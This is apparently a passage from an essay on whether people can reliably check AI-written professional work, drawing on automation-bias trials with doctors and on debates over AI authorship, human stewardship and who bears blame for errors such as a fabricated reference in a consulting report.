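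*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code using AI-written reviews. They found additional minor faults but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time, because the AI's comments redirected their attention. An AI checker that flags 30 trivial problems in the laboratory report could also distract the supervisor from the one that matters.

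Developers have since released better models than any in these trials, so the models' error rates are out of date. The results about people may hold for longer, though users could trust models more as the models' reputation improves.

### What improves checking

The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically, and the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without the training. Subject knowledge seems to help more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found that more advanced trainees had less than a tenth of the odds of automation bias of less advanced trainees. That sample is very small, but the mammogram study also suggests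 that subject knowledge helps.

Asking the AI to explain itself has mixed results. Spitzer and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists detect errors, but radiologists who saw it accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Step-by-step prompting also raised GPT-4's own accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, although it remained in a regression that controlled for the model's correctness. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not undo the harm from biased AI advice.

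Doctors shown a list of five diagnoses did worst, possibly because a long list looks complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see named options stop thinking of others. An analyst who asks the agent for "the five main risks of a merger" may also miss a sixth.

Displaying uncertainty has better support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

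Three language models from different families produced the ratings, so the doctors in effect received a second opinion. This is useful, but it probably works best on planted errors, which other models are not especially likely to make. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Making people wait for an AI's output, or interact with it, can also reduce overreliance. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, this worked better than simple explanations. Htin recommends a stronger version, in which judges must write down their reasoning before they see an algorithm's risk score and then reconcile any difference. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma similarly argue for medical AI that asks doctors to justify their judgements, but they don't test it in a trial.

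Deciding first may make suggestions less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much less once they had formed their own view. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first and still gained almost 12 points. The specialist on the laboratory report therefore probably loses little by searching before reading the draft.

Another approach is to make AI output easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes showing reviewers the facts that a summary left out and the claims that its source does not support. Reviewers can then work through a short list of specific questions, which is easier than searching a polished page for mistakes that may not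 be there.

### When errors become rare

Better models could make people worse at checking by making errors rarer. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target object. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Searching an image differs from reading a report, but a supervisor who has checked 500 references and found them all genuine may well look less carefully at the next one.

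If so, the trials with planted errors probably overestimate how well people catch errors in ordinary work. Half of the recommendations given to the Pakistani doctors were wrong, far more than a professional using a current model would expect. Those doctors also had only six cases, so they had little time to get bored.

Encountering errors may make people more likely to check AI output. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own verification at 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. If the bad experiences taught them to check, fewer users will be careful as models improve. But students who check more also find more fabrications, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

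If a model makes fewer errors, a supervisor can check its work less carefully without more errors reaching the client. Suppose an old model fabricates 5 per cent of references and the supervisor catches 80 per cent of the fabrications, so 1 per cent of all references are fabrications that reach the client. If a new model fabricates 1 per cent, the client is no worse off even if the supervisor catches none of them. But the firm would then be paying for a review that does no good, and the hospital group would be wrong to be reassured by it. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot than the old ones.

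Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage, so that screeners have something to find. A firm could add a few false references to each draft, tell its reviewers that it does so, and remove the false references before release.

### Rules that assume people can check

Ben Green argues that findings like these undermine many laws on AI. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. For example, an agency can buy a faulty tool for scoring benefit claims and answer its critics by pointing to an official who can override the score. If the official rarely notices the faults, claimants are no safer,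 but the agency and the vendor can avoid blame more easily.

Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Courts seem to have made a similar assumption about lawyers. After more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations, lawyers are now instructed to review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) analyses all of the New York courts' AI rules and guidelines and argues that the legal system substitutes process for evidence. An instruction to review carefully does not establish how many errors a careful lawyer will catch. Williams calls for shared measures of error and for benchmarks that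 researchers keep up to date.

Green's critique applies better to some checks than to others. An official who sees only a risk score has nothing independent to compare it with, whereas a lawyer who doubts a citation can look up the case in a few minutes. Lawyers who file fictional cases probably never looked them up. For that kind of error, people can follow a rule that requires checking, and the rule may only need better enforcement.

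Defenders of human oversight can also reply that people's abilities depend on how the task is designed. Qazi and colleagues' doctors gained 7.6 points when uncertainty was displayed, about half of what doctors in the first trial lost to planted errors, though the model and the doctors were different. This is a good reason to redesign reviews but a weaker defence of the existing rules, which, as Htin complains, require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee anything. An employer could comply by giving the supervisor ten minutes to review a finished report. Green's demand for evidence seems right for both kinds of policy, and a consulting firm could meet it by planting errors and publishing how many its reviewers found.

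### Whether it is fair to blame the reviewer

The principle "ought implies can", which philosophers usually credit to Kant, holds that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. By this argument, the supervisor in the laboratory report case could not have detected the error, so had no duty to detect it and does not deserve blame for missing it. Htin makes a legal version of the argument, that a regulator that requires people to do something they can't reliably do has in effect required them to break the rule.

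The argument that someone could not have caught an error fails for reference 12, because anyone can find out that it does not exist. It succeeds for a missing study in an obscure journal that even a specialist's search would not have found. People catch many other errors only some of the time. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors kept their correct answers in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong, or about 65 per cent. Each doctor who gave in could probably have resisted, since most did, so any single miss looks avoidable afterwards. But someone with a 65 per cent chance of catching each error has only a 12 per cent chance of catching five out of five, so catching every error was never realistic.

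One solution is to define the reviewer's duty by actions rather than results. The reviewer can open every reference, find the passage, compare the figures and write down what they did. They deserve blame if they skip these steps without a good excuse, but generally not if they take them and still misread a misleading passage, though they remain answerable for that mistake. This standard also makes allowance for automation bias, which affects a person's judgement of a passage more than their ability to open it.

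A critic might answer that the supervisor was never obliged to detect anything, because they could have declined to sign. On this view, the supervisor's fault is vouching for a report they could not check. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used a similar case against the principle that "ought implies can". Adams promises to meet Brown at six but goes to a film at five. By six, Adams can no longer keep the promise, yet it seems odd to say that the obligation has ended. A supervisor who knows that a proper review takes two days, has two hours, and signs anyway is in much the same position.

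This reply works only if the supervisor knew they could not check the report. Adams knows when the film starts, but people affected by automation bias usually feel that they have judged the matter themselves. A supervisor could read that reviewers generally miss a lot and still believe they are an exception. If the firm has never tested its reviewers, it has given them no reason to think otherwise.

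The supervisor must also have been free to refuse to sign, and a junior manager whose job is at stake hardly is. Even if the manager does refuse, a colleague may sign the report an hour later, so the refusal may clear the manager's conscience without protecting the hospital group. If no reviewer could do the job in the time available, every honest reviewer would refuse, and the firm could not sell the report. That may be the right outcome, but the person who set the deadline is much better placed to bring it about.

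Making reviewers feel more responsible may not improve their checking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on drivers of self-driving vehicles, who said they accepted responsibility while the system was driving. But their sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong, and those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware. The finding about taking back control concerns intentions, not actual driving, but it gives reason to doubt that the threat of blame will keep a supervisor alert all the way to the 40th reference.

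Instead of refusing to sign, the supervisor could sign a statement that they opened all 40 references and compared each with its claim, but that nobody searched for missing studies. The hospital group could then pay for that search or knowingly accept the risk. If the firm insists on an unqualified signature, it is asking for an assurance it knows the supervisor can't give, and it deserves most of the blame if a missing study turns up.

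## Author, curator or steward: names for the human role

A supervisor who opens all 40 references before signing the laboratory report has done real work on it but did not write it. The analyst, who wrote the prompt and tidied the draft, did not write most of it either. Scholars have proposed calling such people authors, designers, curators, guarantors or stewards. The name matters because it carries expectations from an older kind of work. Readers expect an author to know why a sentence is there, but they don't expect a museum curator to have painted the pictures.

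### The rule that an AI cannot be an author

Many medical journals follow the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose January 2026 Recommendations cover AI in Section V. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because authors must take responsibility for the work's accuracy, honesty and originality, and a chatbot can't. Humans are therefore responsible for whatever they submit. They should review and edit AI output carefully, be able to assert that it contains no plagiarism, and give full citations for quoted material. The *Editors’ Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies*, from bioethics journals, also gives accountability as the usual argument for the ban.

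Section V, ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, opens with a different reason for holding humans responsible: AI can produce text that sounds authoritative but is wrong, incomplete or biased. This reason will weaken as models improve, and a busy researcher may eventually ask why anyone still has to check the output. The first reason will not weaken in the same way, because a model that is right 999 times in 1,000 still can't be held responsible for the one error.

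Neither reason shows that the AI did not write the text. An author who dies the day after a paper appears can no longer answer questions about it, but still wrote it, and a hospital's press officer can answer for a statement that a colleague drafted. Readers look to the byline for someone to ask, so it is still reasonable to leave out a model that cannot bear responsibility. ICMJE seems to accept that an AI can write text without being responsible for it, since its rule on plagiarism covers text "produced by the AI".

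A byline also gives credit, and leaving the model out can give a person credit for sentences they didn't write. ICMJE deals with this by asking authors to disclose how they used AI.

Levy tests the argument on human authors. ICMJE requires an author to meet four criteria: contributing substantially to the work's conception or design, drafting or reviewing its content, approving the final version, and agreeing to be accountable for every aspect of it. Levy argues that many people whom medical journals credit as authors don't meet all four. A specialist in data analysis may hardly understand the hypothesis, and perhaps nobody understands every part of a large trial.

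Levy sees three options. Journals could stop requiring accountability, in which case some AI systems may already qualify as authors. They could apply the criteria strictly and create a lower tier of "authorship-lite", but then many important papers would have no full author. Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution, which would exclude AI from authorship and change current practice least. This last option works badly for the laboratory report, because the analyst would answer for the prompt and the specialist for the search for missing studies, but nobody would answer for the passages the agent wrote, which make up most of the report.

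### Texts without authors

Some philosophers go further than ICMJE and argue that a language model's texts have no author. On this conservative view, an author writes intentionally, knows what the text is about and puts it in their own words. Readers who know who the author is know whom to ask for an explanation, whom to praise or blame, who might owe compensation and how seriously to take the text. A declaration of war, for example, is more serious from a president than from a child. A model can't fill any of these roles, so conservatives say it produces texts without authoring them.

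Their liberal opponents point to ordinary speech. A teacher who catches a student cheating might say that ChatGPT is the essay's real author, and most people would agree. Conservatives reply that people also say an automatic door "knew" they were coming. The teacher is objecting that the essay isn't the student's own work, and the objection would be just as fair if a machine had produced the essay by accident. Moderates hold that people may treat a model as if it had beliefs and intentions when this helps predict its output. Conservatives object that moderates should then be ready to blame the model for a racist text, although blame cannot make it feel remorse.

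Much of this dispute is about the word "author", since everyone agrees that the model produced the sentences. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes an odd tension in the proposed compromises. Several writers deny that AI can be an author because it only seems to meet the conditions for authorship, then offer it the role of co-author, which is also normally reserved for humans.

Some conservative arguments are out of date because they concern a chatbot with no connection to the world beyond its training text, whereas the agent in the laboratory case can search the web and open a government evaluation. But the argument from responsibility doesn't depend on how good the system is at finding things out.

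The conservative view is most useful for explaining what people can do with an authorless text. Suppose a snail crossing a beach leaves a trail that looks like the words "I love you". The trail is not a declaration of love until somebody signs it for their partner to find. Similarly, on an account of assertion that requires someone to take responsibility for a sentence's truth, the agent's sentence about a 20 per cent saving is not an assertion until the supervisor signs the report. Pennock (2024), in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, likewise argues that responsible authorship in science is less a matter of authoring a text than of "authorizing" it as a fair account of the evidence.

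However, adopting a text this way takes very little effort. People generally read a greeting card before they sign it, but the supervisor could adopt a long report without reading it. The supervisor would then be answerable to the hospital group for every claim in the report, while knowing no more about those claims than the client does.

### The human as designer or curator

Floridi's *Distant Writing* (2025) gives the person more to do. The title reverses Franco Moretti's "distant reading", the use of computers to find patterns across thousands of books. In distant writing, a "meta-author" conceives a story, sets requirements for it, turns these into prompts, and has a model generate the text. The meta-author then refines the result over many rounds, checks it and assembles the final version. Floridi compares this to architecture. The colonnade in St Peter's Square is Bernini's, although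 he did not make or erect its 284 columns. For Floridi, responsibility matters rather than ownership, and the designer is accountable for the final text.

Floridi is describing fiction, though these stages resemble how the laboratory report was produced. Hamlet can meet Caliban from *The Tempest* as long as the story is coherent, so the checking stage tests for coherence, plausibility and fit with the requirements, and Floridi suggests using a language model for it. Reference 12 would pass all three tests, although Floridi does warn that hallucinations make close reading crucial at this stage. Floridi also observes that writers who use AI can be their own commissioners, whereas Bernini worked for a pope. The consulting firm is in Bernini's position because its client bears the consequences of the work.

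The comparison with architecture is limited because an AI agent differs from the people who carry out an architect's design. A mason who knows stone can warn the architect that a column will crack, and can explain afterwards why it did. The agent may give no warning that it has dropped an important study. The designer also depends on a company they don't control. *Digital Tribulations 16* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2026) finds the method remarkably productive but prefers the term "platform writing" because the technology platforms' business and governance model has not changed.

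Rodrigues (2025), in *Agency and Epistemic Integrity in Distant Writing*, applies Floridi's idea to academic work and calls the person a curator. Rodrigues prefers this word to "editor" or "supervisor" because a curator selects and arranges outside material to make a new whole with its own meaning, while an editor refines what an author has already conceived and a supervisor guides another agent. The curator needs to know how to prompt the model, how to judge its output and, above all, the subject itself. For instance, a model can write a fluent paragraph on Kant's categorical imperative, but it takes someone who knows Kant to see whether the paragraph's example of a false promise really illustrates the principle. Without that knowledge, the curator may release an "epistemic simulacrum", a text with the arguments and citations of scholarship but no understanding behind them.

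In *The Apt Curation Model* (2026), Rodrigues divides the work into four acts, each with its own virtue:

| Act | What it could involve in the laboratory case |
|---|---|
| Architectural design | Deciding what counts as a "saving" and which hospitals are comparable |
| Dialogical refinement | Sending the agent back when its draft ignores urgent tests |
| Evaluative verification | Comparing the 20 per cent figure with the evaluation it came from |
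| Integrative synthesis | Making the costs, risks and advice fit together in one argument |

The model borrows from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who judges a performance like an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. If a skilled archer's arrow is blown off course and then blown back onto the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. For Rodrigues, the human is the author of an AI-assisted text by being the curator whose competence makes it apt.

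An obvious objection is that a curator who approves a true sentence seems merely lucky, since nobody can follow how the model arrived at it. Rodrigues answers with Floridi's idea of levels of abstraction, that the same system can be described by different sets of observable features. The supervisor can't make sense of the model's parameters, but can read its claims and open its sources. If the supervisor compares the 20 per cent figure with the evaluation and corrects it, the corrected sentence is true because of that comparison, however the model produced the original. This seems a good answer for claims that somebody has checked. It doesn't cover unchecked claims or omissions, such as the study on late urgent results, which the supervisor can't find by reading the text because the text leaves it out.

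The model also seems to work better for assigning credit than for deciding who should answer for a failure. If the supervisor checks nothing, a report that happens to be flawless is accurate but not apt, and one that contains reference 12 isn't even accurate. Either way, the text isn't the result of a curator's competence, so under this model the report may have no author just when the hospital group is looking for one. A careful supervisor who misses an obscure study, like a good archer who misses in a sudden gust, was competent but still has to answer to the client.

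In *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, Mollema (2026) praises the article but asks for reasons to use "author" in this way. Before accepting a new model, people should weigh the purposes it serves against their other possible purposes. Those purposes conflict. A promotion committee wants to know whose skill made a paper good, while a reader who finds an error wants someone who will correct it. One word could serve both purposes when the same person wrote the paper and answered for it. Asking people whether they feel like authors won't resolve the conflict, since *Authorship Drift* (2026) cites studies in which users' claims to authorship differed from their measured contributions.

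One clear advantage of "curator" is that curators are responsible for what they leave out. Elabbar (2023) used the word for scientific advisers, without reference to AI, and described their task as "turning an evidential flood into a guided stream". An adviser who leaves out the evidence on late results when advising a hospital group has failed at that task, even if everything the adviser includes is true.

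### Speechwriters and principals

A politician who reads out a speechwriter's words is still accountable for the speech. O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, use such cases to ask who "said" an AI-assisted text. They start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's division of the speaker into three roles. The animator physically produces the words, the author composes them, and the principal is accountable for them and holds the position they express. Because "author" usually covers the last two roles, O'Driscoll and McGreal call the composer the "designer". They conclude that AI can do much of the designer's work but that a human must remain the principal.

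In the laboratory case, the agent and the analyst are designers, and the firm is the principal, with the supervisor acting for it. This division of roles explains how people can answer for words they did not choose. But the politician in the example has a position before the speechwriter starts work. The supervisor had no view about a 20 per cent saving until it appeared in the agent's draft, so the agent supplied part of the message as well as its wording.

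Even light use of AI can change what a text argues. Kato, who uses AI to write academic papers in a second language, reports in *An author's approval has a history* (2026) that it sometimes makes the writing better and the argument worse. O'Driscoll and McGreal acknowledge that their model simplifies, because people often find out what they want to say by writing it. It may be more accurate to say that the supervisor becomes the principal by accepting the report's position, and must understand that position first.

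A text can also have several principals. In 2025, the BBC removed a remark about a president's corruption from its broadcast of a lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman. O'Driscoll and McGreal argue that this edit made the BBC a principal of the broadcast version alongside Bregman. They worry that full accountability would make publishers too timid, so they propose tiers in which authors answer for truth and originality, and publishers for the integrity of review. A consulting firm could divide accountability between the supervisor and its management in the same way. The division is less clear in practice, though, because a supervisor with ten minutes to review a report can't do much to ensure that it's true.

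### Senior authors and guarantors

Senior scientists often set a project's direction and vouch for its integrity as authors without writing any of the paper. *Authorship without writing* argues that using a language model can, under specific conditions, resemble this kind of senior authorship. A talk to the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) described a senior academic who supplies the core idea, discusses an outline with a postdoctoral researcher and later edits that researcher's draft. The speaker then asked whether the academic would still qualify as an author if a language model had written the draft.

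If a senior academic doesn't need to write the sentences when a junior researcher drafts the paper, it is hard to see why they should need to when a model drafts it. But replacing the researcher removes a second person who can answer for the paper. The researcher may remember why they excluded a study, and can refuse to put their name to an exaggerated claim. A light edit is reasonable for the senior academic because someone else has already taken this care. With a model, the academic has to take that care themselves or find another person to do so. A model can also produce far more drafts in a week than a junior researcher can, so a senior author who keeps the same habits will end up vouching for much more work while checking less of it.

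Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, would leave the question of authorship to funders and promotion committees. Schuklenk, an editor of the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, argues that editors cannot reliably find out who composed a manuscript. AI detectors are easy to fool and mistake the prose of non-native English speakers for machine writing. In Schuklenk's view, journals need a "guarantor", an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. This would make people accountable for submitting a text rather than for composing it. Schuklenk credits the idea to Drummond Rennie of the medical journal *JAMA* and colleagues, who proposed it well before generative AI.

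This is probably the clearest answer to whom to blame, and it works whether a person, a model or both wrote the draft. But people can give guarantees without checking anything. Schuklenk mentions authors who submit two or three article-length manuscripts a week on widely different topics, which adds up to more than 100 a year. If a tenth of 100 manuscripts a year contain a serious falsehood and readers discover one in 20 of those, the guarantor would face an embarrassing discovery only once every two years on average. Some people would accept that risk in return for 100 papers a year.

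Schuklenk's indifference to how a text came about also suits an editor better than it suits the guarantor. An editor can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, but a guarantor who has to vouch for 40 references needs to know whether an AI agent supplied them, because that affects which errors to look for.

### What a steward does

A steward is a person entrusted with the reliability of AI-assisted work on behalf of those who rely on it, from commissioning to correction after release. *Intellectual Stewardship* (Zhang, 2026) describes a steward as someone entrusted with resources that do not ultimately belong to them, who is neither a passive caretaker nor an unchecked owner. In the laboratory case, the steward is entrusted with the hospital group's ability to base a decision on the report.

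The steward's role has five requirements. Some are duties, and the others are powers or abilities without which the duties make no sense.

- **Care on behalf of others.** The steward counts the client's possible losses, and those of patients, as well as the firm's. This starts before the agent runs, when the steward makes sure that the question is the one the client needs answered.
- **Power to refuse release.** The steward can hold the report back, cut an unsupported section or add a qualification, and nobody can send it out under the steward's name without their consent.
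- **Competence to judge.** The steward knows enough to choose the right checks and to understand the results. They don't have to be a laboratory scientist, but must recognise when the report needs one.
- **A record.** It lists who checked what, what they found and what they left unchecked.
- **Correction.** The steward stays reachable after release, looks into complaints and tells everyone who received the report about serious errors. If the steward leaves the firm, someone has to take over.

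A good record also makes corrections quicker. If the client discovers that reference 12 is false, the steward can look up who approved it and which other references that person checked.

The competence requirement draws on an interpretation of ICMJE's rules that Levy rejects. On that interpretation, accountability for a paper requires only the ability to set up procedures that would investigate and resolve doubts about it. Levy thinks this asks too little of an author, because a research coordinator who did none of the research could do it. For a steward, the lower requirement is an advantage, because it lets someone take responsibility for a report's reliability without claiming to have written it or to be an expert on everything in it.

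Older roles overlap with the steward's, but each lacks something when an AI has written the draft.

| Role | Main task | Owes it to | Difficulty when an AI wrote the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Composes the text and stands by it | Readers | May not know why a claim is there |
| Editor | Improves a text that someone else conceived | The author and the publisher | Has no author to ask about doubtful passages |
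| Supervisor | Directs and reviews a subordinate's work | The employer | Reviews a system that can't bear consequences |
| Guarantor | Warrants the text and accepts penalties | Whoever receives it | Can give the warrant without checking |
| Fiduciary | Acts loyally in another's interest | A client or defined beneficiaries | Other people may rely on the text too |
| Steward | Keeps the text reliable from commission to correction | Those who rely on it | Depends on time, access and the power to refuse |

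A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. Of the older roles, this is the closest to a steward, but loyalty to a client can conflict with care for other readers. Suppose the hospital group plans to send the report to a health authority and asks the firm to delete a paragraph about late urgent results. An adviser loyal only to the group might be tempted to agree. A steward should refuse, because the authority will also rely on the report. The duty can't extend to everyone who might find the report online, so the steward and the client should agree at the start on who will use it.

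### How others use the word

Granata (2025), in *Notes on a sociology of generative knowledge*, defines "epistemic stewardship" as a cultivated stance that sustains human agency, requires transparency and traceability, and makes independent verification part of institutional routine. In practice, this includes recording where claims came from, having people try to refute a result, and delegating to machines only in proportion to the task. Much of this would help the consulting firm. But Granata is describing a way of organising research, which doesn't require any particular person to be the steward, and a client with a complaint would still need a named person to hold responsible.

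Granata also acknowledges that the framework assumes at least partial access to prompts, datasets and evaluation results, and institutions that can enforce disclosure and verification. It doesn't extend to highly proprietary platforms that forbid audits, and Granata gives OpenAI as an example. A firm that buys a commercial agent may therefore fall outside it. The five requirements above demand less, since the firm can look up a reference without access to the model that produced it, though the agent's log would make them much easier to meet.

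Zhang's "intellectual stewardship" is a concept from education in which students act as stewards of knowledge, of the tools for working with it and of their own time. They learn to judge which work is worth doing, with what help and for what purpose. Zhang's five principles include ethical judgement and helping the community to grow. These are aims for a person's development over years, and a supervisor could not use them to decide whether to release a particular report.

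Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, describe authorship itself as "ethical and epistemic stewardship over hybrid writing systems". They consider AI authorship a category mistake and insist that identifiable humans remain answerable, even when the technology is opaque. This definition would let people keep the familiar word "author", but it brings back Mollema's difficulty, because the same word would have to cover both credit and care.

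No professional code yet seems to use "steward" for the person who releases AI-assisted work. Section V of ICMJE's Recommendations refers to authors and humans but not to stewards. Other codes use the word for different things. In the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code of ethics, leaders have a duty to be good stewards of computer systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Britain's Stewardship Code is for investors who manage other people's money.

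### A steward in name only

Suppose the consulting firm appoints a junior manager as "AI steward" for 30 reports a week. The manager receives each one as a finished document, without the prompt or the agent's log, and a partner can release it over the manager's objection.

With 40 references in each report, the manager has 1,200 to check each week. Looking them all up would take 60 hours at three minutes each, and comparing each one with the claim it is cited for would take 300 hours at 15 minutes each. The manager can sample a few references or skim the prose, but neither would justify telling a client that the report is reliable.

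More time would solve only part of the problem. Without the log, the manager can't see which studies the agent opened but didn't use. If the firm doesn't pay for the journals, the manager may be able to confirm that an article exists but not read the relevant passage.

Now suppose the firm supplies the hours, the log and the journals. The manager finds that reference 12 is false and asks for a correction, but the partner sends the report out anyway to meet a deadline. The manager reviewed the report well and had no part in the decision to release it with a known error. The hospital group should therefore hold the partner accountable for that decision, regardless of how the firm's organisation chart assigns responsibility.

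A managing partner may have the power to stop every report in the firm and know nothing about any of them, so this power alone doesn't make the partner the real steward. The power to refuse is useful only to someone who knows enough to use it. The firm can divide the checking among several people, but one person has to receive all their findings and be able to act on them.

The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* reports a warning that heavy reliance on AI agents may leave no human clearly responsible when fabricated information or other errors cause harm. Appointing a powerless steward makes the lack of a responsible person harder to notice. A careful client might ask who had reviewed an unsigned report, but a name with an impressive title suggests that someone already has.

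Most real cases will be less extreme. A manager might have five hours for a review that needs ten, or the authority to delay a report for two days but not to stop it. Two days may be enough to correct a false reference but not to commission a search for missing studies. Within these limits, the manager could act as steward for a short factual briefing, but not for advice on a merger.

### Whether the word flatters

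A sceptic might say that "steward" is a flattering name for someone who proofreads AI output and takes the blame for its errors. Zhang's examples of wise stewards are Joseph, who stored Egypt's grain before a famine, and Guan Zhong, who reorganised the markets and armies of an ancient Chinese state. Both had the authority of a prime minister, whereas the junior manager can only check a finished document before a deadline. The title costs the firm nothing, and it may persuade someone to accept a risk that they would refuse if they were called the "final checker".

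The experience of investors in Britain gives some support to this worry. Under the Stewardship Code, large institutions could call themselves stewards without having to show that it made much difference. In 2018, John Kingman's official review of the accounting regulator concluded that the code was not effective in practice and recommended a focus on outcomes rather than statements of policy.

Comparing the steward to a proofreader understates the work, however. A proofreader who finds an ambiguous sentence can ask the author what it means. If an agent wrote the report, there may be no one who meant anything by the sentence, so the steward has to decide what the firm is prepared to claim and then find out whether it is true. This is a reason to give the steward more time and authority than a proofreader, and it makes it even less fair to blame a steward who has neither.

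Mollema's demand for reasons applies to "steward" as much as to "author". The best reason for using "steward" is that it directs attention to the people who rely on the work and covers the period before drafting and after release, which "reviewer" and "guarantor" do not. It also leaves open who deserves credit for the prose, which helps when the person who signs already risks more blame than praise. But the word is vague, and it sounds virtuous in a way that an employer could exploit, so it seems worth using only for someone who meets all five requirements. If the junior manager's job is to look over finished reports, the firm should call the manager a reviewer and say what the review covers.

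A client can test whether the title of steward means anything by asking how often the steward has refused to release a report or insisted on a change. A steward who has approved 200 reports in a row without altering one may have excellent colleagues, but more probably has too little time or power. The client can also ask what happens when a partner overrules the steward. In a firm that takes the role seriously, the partner's name then replaces the steward's on the report.

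## What employers and developers owe

When a partner overrules the steward and sends out the laboratory report, it is easy to see who should answer for it. It is harder when nobody is overruled, but the firm has allowed ten minutes for the review, the supervisor signs, and the report reaches the hospital group with reference 12 in it. The client will probably complain first to the supervisor, who signed the report. But the supervisor didn't choose the agent or the deadline and had no say in how the model was built.

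### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. The term refers to the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple in a crash so that the driver survives. In a moral crumple zone, people blame someone who had limited control over the system, which protects the system's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Naughton's column *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet, and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber.

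At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The complaint about moral crumple zones is that the person's fault, which may well be real, becomes the whole explanation.

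The pilots had minutes to act, but a supervisor can hold a report for a week. A supervisor with enough time, the agent's log and the power to refuse is therefore not in a moral crumple zone, and neither is one who had two free hours and used them for something else. The firm creates the crumple zone when it takes away the time or the power to refuse but still requires the supervisor to sign.

Blaming only the signatory also gives the firm little reason to change. Suppose it sells 500 reports a year and saves £1,000 on each by not comparing claims with their sources. That saves it £500,000 a year. Clients catch a serious error twice a year, and each time the firm dismisses a supervisor and spends £50,000 on a replacement, who will do no better because they also get ten minutes. The firm is still £400,000 better off, and its clients bear the consequences of the errors nobody catches.

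### Many hands and agency laundering

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to find anyone responsible for the result. Several people's decisions also shaped the laboratory report. A purchasing team picked an agent that keeps no log because it was cheaper. A manager set the review at ten minutes because earlier reports had caused no complaints. A partner promised delivery by Friday, and the analyst reused a standard prompt. Each choice looks reasonable or only slightly careless, but together they made a false reference very likely to get through.

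Holding the signatory responsible ensures that someone is accountable, but it doesn't make the supervisor the right person to blame for the purchasing team's choice. It may also stop anyone from looking into that choice.

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's own part in a decision by attributing it to a technology. Suppose the partner wants the report to favour a merger, has the analyst ask the agent to find savings, and then tells the client that "the analysis found" them. If the merger goes badly, the partner can blame the AI. This is less innocent than a case of many hands, which can arise without anyone intending to avoid blame, because the partner helped to create the confusion and benefits from it.

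A firm can draw attention away from its managers by saying "our reviewer approved it" just as well as by saying "the AI got it wrong", and the first sounds more responsible. Ben Green criticizes human oversight in government for giving agencies someone to blame, and his criticism applies to firms too.

### Sharing responsibility without diluting it

The case for holding the signatory solely responsible is mostly practical. A supervisor who knows that no excuse will work has a strong reason to check the work, and the client knows whom to ask about it. When several parties share responsibility, each can blame the others and may take less care. In the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Vos (2026), a senior English judge, said that any lawyer who allows false material to go out under their name deserves the full professional sanctions, whether it came from the lawyer, a trainee or a language model.

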